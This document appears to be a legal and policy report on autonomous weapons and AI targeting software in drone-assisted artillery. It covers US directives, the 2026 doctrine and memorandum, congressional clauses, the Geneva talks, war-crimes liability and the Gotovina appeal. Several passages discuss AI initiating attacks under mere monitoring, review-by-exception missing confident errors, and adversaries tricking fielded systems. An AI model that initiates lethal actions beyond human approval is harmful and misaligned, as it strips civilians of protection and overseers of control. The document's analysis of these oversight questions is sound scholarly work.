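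The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for any other autonomous weapon if there is an urgent military need. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are or how often officials use the waiver.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is less strict than people often say, and it does not guarantee that a human is in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 version, and it is not in the 2023 version either. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may describe current practice. Lieber Institute's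 *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on the American position, suggests that operators must in practice be able to override a system. That is true by definition of an operator-supervised weapon, but the directive also allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises, if senior officials approve them.

### Sorting the weapons in the artillery chain

The directive does not classify munitions by name. The categories in the table are inferences from applying the directive's definitions to the weapons and software of drone-assisted artillery.

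| Weapon or software | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software on a separate screen | Outside the directive, if it is not part of a weapon system | No |
| Recognition software in an armed drone that marks targets for its operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ordinary shell | Outside the directive, as an unguided munition | No |
| Laser-guided shell, or drone that a pilot steers through a cable | Outside the directive, because the operator guides it | No |
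| Sensor-fuzed shell fired at tanks that an observer has found | Probably semi-autonomous | No |
| Sensor-fuzed shell fired at an area that may contain tanks | Arguably autonomous | Yes, if so |
| Attack drone that tracks a target its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack drone that searches an area for trucks | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone with an operator who can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because it attacks instead of defending |

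The sensor-fuzed shell is the hardest to classify, because the same shell could be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in another. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave a semi-autonomous weapon to attack its members. A general class, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group. A homing weapon can also qualify as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that maximize the likelihood that its sensor will find only the selected targets. Firing at four tanks alone in a field would meet this test. Firing at a tank that might be somewhere on a farm, among tractors and cars, probably would not.

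The directive probably covers the shell, although its exemption for unguided munitions could be read to include the shell, which does not steer in flight. The directive expressly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and it would be odd to exempt a weapon with the same ability because it cannot steer. Work's explanation that the Pentagon calls sensor-fuzed weapons semi-autonomous also counts against the exemption.

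A target group can also split up before the weapon arrives. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for them one by one. At 30 km/h, each tank could have driven 10 kilometres, so the search area could exceed 300 square kilometres. A tank found in that area might belong to another unit that nobody chose as a target.

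The tracking drone is easier to classify, because the directive lists steering towards a selected target as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. The problem is that the software may shift the aim to something the pilot never selected, such as a civilian car beside the truck. The directive would treat a hit on the car as an "unintended engagement". It requires developers to make such engagements acceptably unlikely through design and testing, but not to reduce the risk so far that the weapon could never attack anything.

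Armies sometimes choose not to use a weapon's ability to act autonomously. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed its Altius, an American drone, as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each target. The directive sensibly requires the senior review for a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, unless it is for one of the exempt uses, and bars commanders from switching a semi-autonomous weapon to autonomous attacks without specific approval.

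### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. The new edition is not classified, but the Pentagon did not announce it, and the latest edition available online dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters saw the new edition and described it in an article carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The passage describes how targeting may develop but does not authorise anyone to use such systems now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

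The family's safety depends on which actions the AI would initiate. They would be safer if the software detected the farmhouse and sent the drone round the trees for a second look without waiting for permission. They would be in more danger if it sent the fire mission to the battery and left the commander to cancel it. If the commander was on the radio for half a minute, the gun would fire under monitoring, whereas nothing would happen under today's arrangement.

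The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It acknowledges that AI-assisted decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military still develops targets mainly from intelligence reports, satellite images and other human investigation, and insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. This is hard to reconcile with Manson's report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, unless most of that processing ends well before the choice of what to attack.

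On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. It does not mention human judgment. A system could meet the definition if a person approves every attack, or if a person watches it attack and corrects it afterwards. A revised directive could therefore follow the memorandum closely and still weaken the human check before an attack. It could also keep the present standard, since the memorandum does not instruct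 the Pentagon to drop it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the short deadline would lead to hasty testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident on an ally's soil, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

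The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon had not published a revised directive. It may have written one, since it approved the April doctrine without announcing it. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy.

The memorandum also reduces the influence of the companies that supply the software. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to remove contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Nguyen and Horowitz note in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that the memorandum leaves accountability for military AI with the chain of command instead of outside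 regulators. Because suppliers and regulators have less influence, the limits depend more on the Pentagon's own rules and on Congress.

### The human-judgment clauses in the defence bill

Congress could turn the directive's standard into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the standard into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

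The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also make the directive's review process a legal requirement, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee nonetheless urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

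Read literally, the duty in these clauses to let operators intervene would exclude a drone that searches for targets without a radio link, since nobody could stop it after launch. The directive would allow the same drone if senior officials approved it. The clauses' actual effect would depend on their definitions and exceptions. Legislation would also bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own directive does, because only Congress could repeal it.

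The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves most of the details to the department. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Democrats opposed it mainly because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had already blocked the Senate's bill for the same reason, in a 50 to 46 vote on whether to begin debate, which stalled the clauses on human judgment.

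Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The bill had still not become law in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether Congress would back another of the bill's proposals, a new command for autonomous warfare.

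Both bills expire if Congress does not finish work on them by 3 January 2027. The clauses could well return in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers. Jack Reed, whose own bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee that wrote that text.

### Britain and other armies

Britain's 2022 Ministry of Defence policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The campaign group Article 36 had objected to the second approach in 2013.

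Slides about Britain's planned digital targeting web, revealed by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in November 2026, describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". The slides do not set policy, and "targeting" covers a lot of work besides the decision to fire. Software could sort images and pass on coordinates by default while an officer still approved each attack, which would make the system a faster version of the American chain.

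If human review by exception applies to the attack itself, its meaning depends on what counts as an exception. A system might refer low confidence scores and targets near protected buildings to a person. This could fail badly in the farmhouse case if the software classified the dairy's vehicle as a military truck with high confidence and the database listed the house as abandoned. The system would then not refer the attack to anyone. Review by exception works for problems the software can detect, but the most dangerous errors may look normal. Even so, the arrangement could fit within the 2022 policy if the ministry accepted the settings as sufficient human involvement.

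Ukraine's official position is that a human operator makes the final decision to attack, although an August 2026 release from its Ministry of Defence does not make clear whether this applies to every weapon. Israel has argued at the UN that existing law is enough and that people exercise judgment while they develop, test, approve and deploy a weapon. Israel's argument, like Ekelhof's, places much of the human role before the attack, though the Israeli army also says that analysts must check each target.

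Russia and China rely more on narrow definitions. In its working papers for the UN talks, Russia has defined a lethal autonomous weapon as an uncrewed system, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any involvement by an operator. This excludes sensor-fuzed shells, which are ordnance, and might exclude attack drones that destroy themselves on impact, since they might count as ordnance too. The definition could also exclude any weapon whose operator has even a small role, such as choosing the search area.

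China's 2018 position paper lists five features of the weapons that concern it:

- They are lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point while they carry out the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the conditions and the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect.

China has supported a ban on using such weapons, but an army would have little use for a weapon with all five features because it could not aim or stop it. A Russian V2U drone with no communications hardware might have the first three, but it looks for particular kinds of object and shows no sign of teaching itself new abilities. China could support a ban on these terms without giving up any weapon described so far.

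### The talks in Geneva

Governments first put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to these weapons, and people cannot hand their responsibility to a machine.

Governments remained far apart at the March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's account. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", from a weapon's design to its use. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

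The American phrase is mostly about how the approver behaved, while "control" also depends on what the approver knew and could change. An approver might see only the words "enemy truck", believe them, and follow every step of the procedure before approving six shells. That person could claim to have acted in good faith and with care, but on Article 36's account did not control the attack.

American diplomats argue that existing law already requires human judgment in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They also warn that a fixed standard would hold back armies that obey it while their enemies ignore it. Finally, they say that commanders, operators and the officials who approve a weapon stay accountable under present rules.

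The warning about enemies applies more strongly to missile defence than to a strike on a parked truck. The argument from existing law can also support a treaty, because if the law already requires this judgment, writing it down should place little extra burden on a law-abiding army. The United States answers that the right amount of human input varies too much for one rule. In the Lieber Institute's example, a defence against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. This is a good argument against a single threshold for every weapon, but a treaty could set different limits for different kinds of weapon, as the ICRC has proposed.

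The experts agreed on a text by consensus in September 2026. Because any state can block a consensus, the agreement let each state keep its own view on whether the text should become binding law.

At the convention's review conference, ministers and diplomats agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules, and gave the experts two years to draw them up. They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and that Russia also resisted binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding ban by 2026.

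Supporters of a treaty got a much shorter timetable than the United States wanted, while opponents kept open the option of a non-binding text. The consensus rule makes a strict treaty unlikely by 2028 unless the United States and Russia change their positions. A non-binding text could still be useful if it led governments to publish how they apply words like "appropriate", though it would provide no way to hold them to what they published.

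### Software that stays outside the rules

In the farmhouse case, software labels the truck, checks the house against a database and prepares the fire mission, and an officer approves six ordinary shells after half a minute. Directive 3000.09 may not cover any part of this attack, because the shells are unguided and the software is not a weapon. The directive does cover a drone that tracks a truck after the drone's pilot has watched the truck for ten minutes, even though the pilot exercised far more judgment in choosing the target.

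The directive arguably applies more broadly. Its definition of a weapon system, taken from the Pentagon's dictionary, includes a weapon's related equipment and personnel. It also lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. On this reading, a howitzer and the recognition software that sends it fire missions directly could together form one semi-autonomous weapon system. The developers would then have to test the software realistically and design clear controls, though the senior review still would not apply. The argument is weaker for software such as Avengers, which sends its cues to a map shared by many units.

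The law of war covers the attack in any case, and commanders answer for it under their rules of engagement. But no rule requires anyone to test the targeting advice before officers rely on it.

The Pentagon's general AI policy, a 2021 memo, sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", which include verification and monitoring and apply to targeting software as well as weapons. But the memo has less force than a department instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which automatically identify targets. Officials on four of the ten said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after it entered service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible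 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects show that officials can build military AI without following the tenets closely, but they are too few to estimate how common this is among the rest, and some were at an early stage.

Several proposals would regulate advisory software more strictly. Just Security calls for the revised directive to clarify where AI that plans and recommends attacks fits, since autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons. Gallego's letter treats a bad recommendation from targeting software as the same kind of danger as a faulty weapon. The Senate's clauses cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so the requirement to record the data and logic behind a target could extend to recognition software, depending on the final definitions.

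The Lieber Institute article focuses on human review and suggests minimum procedures for it, software that better explains its output, and stricter control for the riskiest functions. Guyot and Moyes, writing for Article 36, go furthest and call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist.

One objection to all of these rules is that "decision support" covers too much. It includes digital maps, ammunition counts and the ballistic calculations that AFATDS has done since 1995. Requiring a senior review for each of them would waste a great deal of time. Lawmakers could limit the rules to software that labels, ranks or recommends targets, but some software would still be hard to classify. A map filter that shows only trucks near the front does not recommend anything, yet a busy officer may treat those trucks as a list of targets.

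Strict rules on decision-support software could also delay programs that protect people, such as one that notices a shepherd in the strike area or finds that a supposed barracks has a school's website. Guyot and Moyes's proposal partly avoids this problem because it concerns software that recommends targets. But Maven used the same kind of recognition to find vehicles and the shepherd, so a ban would have to distinguish between using a program to find targets and using it to spot civilians.

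Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can check a crashed drone for an antenna, but a shell crater doesn't show what an officer saw on screen before the strike, and armies would be reluctant to let rivals read their targeting software. Governments could promise to keep records and release them after an alleged violation, but they would control those records.

The American case for flexibility is weaker against a testing requirement than against a fixed level of human control. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests for weapons without dictating how an operator must use them. The Pentagon could apply the same requirement to software that labels targets, and make developers report false alarms in the places where troops will use it. Commanders could still decide how much to rely on the results.

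Such a rule would need staff to carry it out. The Senate's clauses would put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of checking these systems, but that office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The division that helps teach the responsible-AI tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

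## Legal responsibility for an unlawful strike

Officers remain bound by the law of war even when nobody has properly tested their software. If a strike hits a dairy truck mistaken for a military vehicle, responsibility could fall on the person who approved the strike, on a commander, on the state or, less often, on a supplier. The legal test is different for each, so a state can owe compensation for a strike even if nobody involved committed a crime.

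### Who plans or decides upon an attack

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, which sets out the rule on precautions, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Above all, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Sari notes that the duty to verify is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

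The article does not mention rank. Switzerland once declared that these duties bound only commanders of battalions or larger units, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005. Ukraine's army delegates engagement authority so far down that a battery commander or the leader of a small strike crew can decide whether to attack.

In the farmhouse case, the officer who approved the six shells clearly decided upon the attack. The brigade commander, who made trucks a priority and set the approval rules, arguably helped to plan it. The reviewer who labelled the truck and the clerk who recorded the house as abandoned supplied facts. The gun crew carried out an order, and the software cannot owe a legal duty.

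Sari divides verification into four tasks. In the farmhouse case, they could fall to different people:

| Task | Who might do it | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Drone crew, with the software | A tarpaulin hides the milk tank |
| Judge how reliable it is | Reviewer | The label reaches the approver without the reviewer's doubts |
| Decide whether the object is legally a target | Approver | The approver assumes that any army-style truck is one |
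| Establish which object the attack will hit | Drone crew and fire direction centre | The coordinates belong to another vehicle |

An approver may rely on colleagues for some of these tasks but needs a reason to think they did them. An approver who cannot tell whether "enemy truck" was an observation or a guess must ask or refuse approval. If Villar is right that a finished target profile contains too little information for an approver to judge the attack, an approver who accepts one without further checks has not done what Article 57 requires and cannot use the software's role as an excuse.

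Legal responsibility depends heavily on the meaning of "feasible". West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, recounts that Britain and other states took it to mean whatever was practically possible in the circumstances, including circumstances that affected the operation's success. According to the official commentary on the Protocol, this reading is too broad because it could put the mission ahead of civilians. A battery under fire can check less than one watching a parked truck, but an officer can't skip an easy check merely because it would slow the attack.

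West adds that commanders must use software where it would feasibly improve verification, and must not rely on it where the people available would do better. The rule is sensible, but a commander can follow it only if they know how well the software and the people perform in that place. For the farmhouse, the commander would need to know how often the software and the reviewers each mistake a civilian truck for a military one, and no army has published such error rates.

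Article 52 of the Protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is not in military use. This rule covers the farmhouse and should also cover a dairy truck. But it helps only if the approver knows about the doubt, and the label "enemy truck" doesn't show it.

Article 57 also contains a duty to call off an attack that proves unlawful, and this duty extends to the people who carry it out. If the drone crew spots the milk tank after two of the six shells have been fired, the crew must call for the guns to stop, even though somebody else approved the mission. The gun crew can hardly breach this duty before that call, because they cannot see the truck.

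### When a mistake becomes a war crime

A careless breach of Article 57 is unlawful but not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under Article 30 of the Statute, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

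A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent. An officer who sincerely believes that a dairy truck belongs to the enemy does not intend to attack a civilian object, even if the belief is foolish. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, can therefore help the defence, because it makes it easier to show that an approver believed the software's identification of the target.

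The Protocol's own list of grave breaches uses the word "wilfully". In the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that this includes recklessness but not negligence. An approver is reckless if they realise that the truck may well be civilian and fire without caring, and negligent if they never think about it but should have. The reckless approver could be guilty of a war crime on the tribunal's reading, but would be much harder to convict under the Rome Statute's wording.

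National law can cover some failures that fall outside the law of war crimes. The US military code, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. A court martial on that charge would not convict an officer of a war crime, but it could establish that the officer failed to make a required check.

### What commanders and states answer for

Commanders are responsible for their own unlawful orders, like anyone else. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be criminally responsible for the crimes of their subordinates. A prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

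- Subordinates committed a war crime or were about to.
- The commander had effective control over them.
- The commander knew about the crime, or had reason to know.
- The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to punish those responsible.

West argues that autonomous weapons leave the doctrine of command responsibility intact, and that commanders should have to understand reasonably well how a weapon works, use it as intended and within the law, and investigate when it goes wrong. These are good standards, but the doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate, and software is not a subordinate who can commit one. If the person who approved the strike made a sincere mistake, that person committed no war crime either, so the commander had none to prevent or punish. A prosecutor would then need to charge the commander over the commander's own decisions,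 such as sending a drone that attacks any truck into farmland full of civilian trucks.

Following the lawyer Afonso Seixas-Nunes, West distinguishes a malfunction, which is an unforeseeable hardware failure, from an error, which is an unforeseeable software failure. Nobody is at fault in either case, so nobody has committed a crime. But if tests show that software wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles, anyone who has read the results can foresee that it will flag some, even without knowing which. A commander who ignores those results can't claim that the next false alarm was unforeseeable.

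A claim against the state avoids many of these difficulties, because the claimant need not prove which soldier made the mistake or that anyone had criminal intent. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which West treats as customary law, the claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke an international obligation. The Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires compensation where the case demands it.

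This makes state responsibility a good answer to what Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands" problem, where a system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people over its lifetime. But a state is still responsible only if a rule was broken. West explains that the lawfulness of an attack depends on the information available when it began. If the army did everything feasible and was still wrong, the usual view is that it broke no rule and owes nothing. The dairy driver's family would also normally need their government to bring the claim, since international law rarely lets individuals sue a foreign state over a wartime attack.

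### Weapons reviews and suppliers

States also have duties before they use a weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A search drone clearly needs such a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether advisory software does.

The ICRC argues that software built into a weapon platform is part of the means of warfare, and that software that influences how forces use their weapons can be a method of warfare. On that view, a program that labels trucks for a howitzer battery would need a review even though Directive 3000.09 might not cover it. The ICRC's reading is the better one if the software's labels routinely determine what the guns hit. If a review covered only the howitzer, a gun that reliably hits its coordinates would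 pass, even if those coordinates were often those of civilian sites.

Neither the lack of a review nor a favourable one determines by itself whether a later strike was lawful. But the reviewers' file could show what the army knew about false alarms, which matters when a commander claims an error was unforeseeable.

Developers are further from the strike and would be harder to prosecute. The Rome Statute covers people, not companies. Its main provision on assistance requires a person to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and selling mediocre recognition software falls well short of that. An engineer who deliberately programmed a drone to attack dairy trucks could meet that requirement.

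West thinks that existing law can hold manufacturers and programmers accountable for negligence, recklessness or intent, but gives little detail. In the United States, civil claims face serious obstacles. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The disclosure condition gives a developer a strong reason to report a high false-alarm rate. But a developer who never measured the rate would have nothing to disclose, which is a reason for contracts to require the measurement.

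Even a claim that meets those tests can fail because the harm happened in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, relying on the combat exception to the law that lets people sue the government. The family at the farmhouse would probably face the same obstacle if they sued an American supplier in an American court.

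### Gotovina and the 200-metre margin

*Margin of Error*, a law article, points out that courts have seldom applied the law of war to ordinary artillery fire. The leading case concerns Operation Storm, in which Croatia retook the Serb-held Krajina region in August 1995. General Ante Gotovina, who commanded the southern part of the operation, issued an order on 2 August that included "putting the towns" of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". Over the next few days, Croatian forces fired at least 900 shells and rockets at Knin alone.

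In April 2011 the ICTY's trial chamber sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who commanded Croatia's special police in the operation, to 18. It found that both had joined a criminal plan to drive Serb civilians out of the region permanently, largely through unlawful shelling. The judges studied where the shells had landed to decide whether Gotovina's order meant "shell the military targets in these towns" or "shell these towns".

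If a shell landed within 200 metres of a lawful target, the judges accepted that the gunners had aimed at that target. They counted any shell that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. They found that at least 50 projectiles had landed in parts of Knin 300 to 700 metres from any identified target. At least four had landed close to the hospital, about 450 metres from the nearest identified target.

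No witness had proposed 200 metres. In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (2012) sets out what the trial judges had heard:

| Witness | Estimate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | Up to 55 metres in range from internal causes, plus 18 to 60 metres for each outside factor, such as wind | Based on a different gun firing 14.5 km, while the guns were 25 to 27 km from Knin |
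| Rajčić, the Croatian artillery chief | About 70 to 75 metres in range for a gun firing 26 km | Apparently left out the outside factors |
| Leslie, an officer with the UN in Knin | Within 400 metres is acceptable for a first shot | Did not testify as an artillery expert |

The appeal judges agreed unanimously that the 200-metre margin had no basis in this evidence. The trial chamber had also used the same margin for all four towns, although the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres, and for both rocket launchers and more accurate guns.

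The judges disagreed about whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), three of the five held that, without the margin, no reasonable court could find the shelling unlawful beyond reasonable doubt. Some shells that landed far from targets might have been inaccurate, and others might have been aimed at military vehicles moving through Knin. The majority found the other evidence, including the wording of the order, too ambiguous to prove the shelling unlawful. Every conviction depended on the criminal plan, and the finding that this plan existed depended mainly on the shelling being unlawful, so the court acquitted both men. It also declined to convict either man for failing to control subordinates.

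Judge Carmel Agius, who dissented, accepted that the margin was wrong but thought the distant impacts still counted as evidence. Even the most generous witness had allowed only 400 metres, and only for a first shot. Agius asked how gunners who could hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. According to the SENSE Center, Judge Fausto Pocar, who also dissented, complained that the majority had not replaced the standard it rejected, and asked whether it wanted 400 metres, 100 or none.

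A calculation shows why the missing evidence mattered so much. Suppose gunners fire 900 shells, each at a lawful fixed target, and their range errors follow a bell curve.

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Shells expected to land more than 400 metres off |
|---|---|
| 100 metres | Fewer than 1 |
| 150 metres | About 7 |
| 200 metres | About 41 |

Gotovina's lawyers told the appeal court that only 13 impacts fell outside a 400-metre margin, and the prosecution did not rebut this. Those impacts would be powerful evidence against gunners with a typical error of 100 metres, but unremarkable if the typical error was 200 metres. The prosecution needed to show which figure was closer to the true error for these guns and rockets, at these distances and in that week's weather, but it had not.

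The majority was therefore right to reject a margin of error that nobody had justified. But Agius had a good point about the most distant impacts. Whatever the exact margin, a shell that fell near the cemetery, about 700 metres from the nearest target, is harder to explain as a miss than one that fell 250 metres away. The hit on the police car is a weaker argument, since one hit among 900 projectiles could be luck.

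Percentages can also mislead in such a case. Military experts who supported Gotovina argued that only 4 per cent of the shells had missed military targets, according to the SENSE Center. But the trial judges had established exact impact points for only some of the 900 shells. Fifty distant impacts are about 6 per cent of 900, but they would be a third of the known impacts if investigators had located just 150.

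A fixed margin can also hide unlawful fire. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres, so ten well-separated targets would put up to 1.3 square kilometres of a town inside the margin. Gunners who fired at the town at random would land many shells within 200 metres of a military target, and those shells would all count as properly aimed under the test.

The judges also disagreed about proportionality. Croatian guns fired 12 shells at an apartment building where the army believed the Serb leader Milan Martić might be. The trial chamber called this disproportionate because of the number and type of shells, the firing distance, the residential area and the time of day. The appeal majority gave that conclusion little weight, partly because the trial chamber had made no findings about actual casualties or damage. Agius replied that such findings were unnecessary.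 He has the better argument on this point, because the rule concerns the harm an attacker should expect before firing. An officer who orders six shells 40 metres from an occupied house is accountable for the harm that should have been expected, even if the family escapes.

The appeal judges in *Gotovina* expressly declined to rule on how accurate artillery must be near civilians. The case mainly shows the risk of inferring intent from craters. A digital fire mission can make it easier to establish where the attacker aimed because it records the intended coordinates, whereas some Croatian artillery reports were incomplete or in code. In the farmhouse strike, though, everyone would agree that the officer aimed at the truck. They would disagree about what the officer thought the truck was, which the position of the craters cannot show.

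### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is the alleged situation in which a machine causes wrongful harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
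2. A learning machine acts on rules that it formed from data, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict what it will do.
3. Therefore, neither can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it causes.
4. Society will not give up such machines, so it will have to live with the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007) but reached a stricter conclusion. Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and asks who that could be when a fully autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. The designers may have warned that this could happen. The commander ordered the weapon's use, but the more freely the weapon chooses, the less that order determines whom it kills. The weapon itself cannot meaningfully be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons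 is wrong because none of the three can be held responsible.

These arguments fit recognition software less well than they might suggest. Sparrow had in mind machines that choose for their own reasons, which a program that draws boxes around trucks does not do. Matthias's second premise is closer to current systems, because engineers cannot predict how a detector will label every picture. But they can measure how often it is wrong. People hold a driver responsible for driving with bad brakes even if the driver did not predict exactly where the crash would happen.

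The most common reply is that commanders are responsible for using a system they do not understand. West takes this position and argues that commanders need predictable systems, training and discipline before they accept liability for those systems. The reply works well when a commander ignored test results or never asked for any, but less well when the commander asked, received reassuring figures, and the software then failed in a way the tests had missed. Blaming the commander for the resulting death in that case would be close to punishing bad luck.

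Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026) also objects that approvers get the blame because they were the last to touch the decision, even if they had neither the time nor the information to challenge the software. It proposes asking whether the approver could explain why the software recommended the target, had enough time for a legal assessment, and was free to refuse. An approver who fails these tests because of how the army arranged the work is a poor person to blame. Someone may still be responsible, which is a reason to look further up the chain of command for whoever made those arrangements.

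Others reply that the gap is in proof rather than law. On this view, somebody usually was careless, but investigators cannot establish who, because many people built, tested, configured and used the system. West points out that other weapons have the same problem. *Gotovina* supports this, since the judges could not agree on what human gunners had been aiming at with ordinary guns. Still, a practical gap matters as much to the family at the farmhouse as a legal one would. An army makes proof harder when it chooses to buy software that keeps no record of its recommendations.

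Neither reply deals with harm that was nobody's fault. This kind of harm is much older than AI, because gunners with maps and binoculars also made honest mistakes. Software can make it more common simply by letting armies strike more often.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2022) that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation. Under this proposal, the family of a dairy driver killed by shelling would have to show that the army's shell killed the driver, but not that anyone had been careless.

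Such a system would also give armies a financial reason to check targets more carefully. If an army paid $200,000 for each civilian vehicle it hit by mistake, ten mistakes a month would cost it $2 million. A second reviewer who prevented eight of them would save $1.6 million a month, far more than the reviewer's pay.

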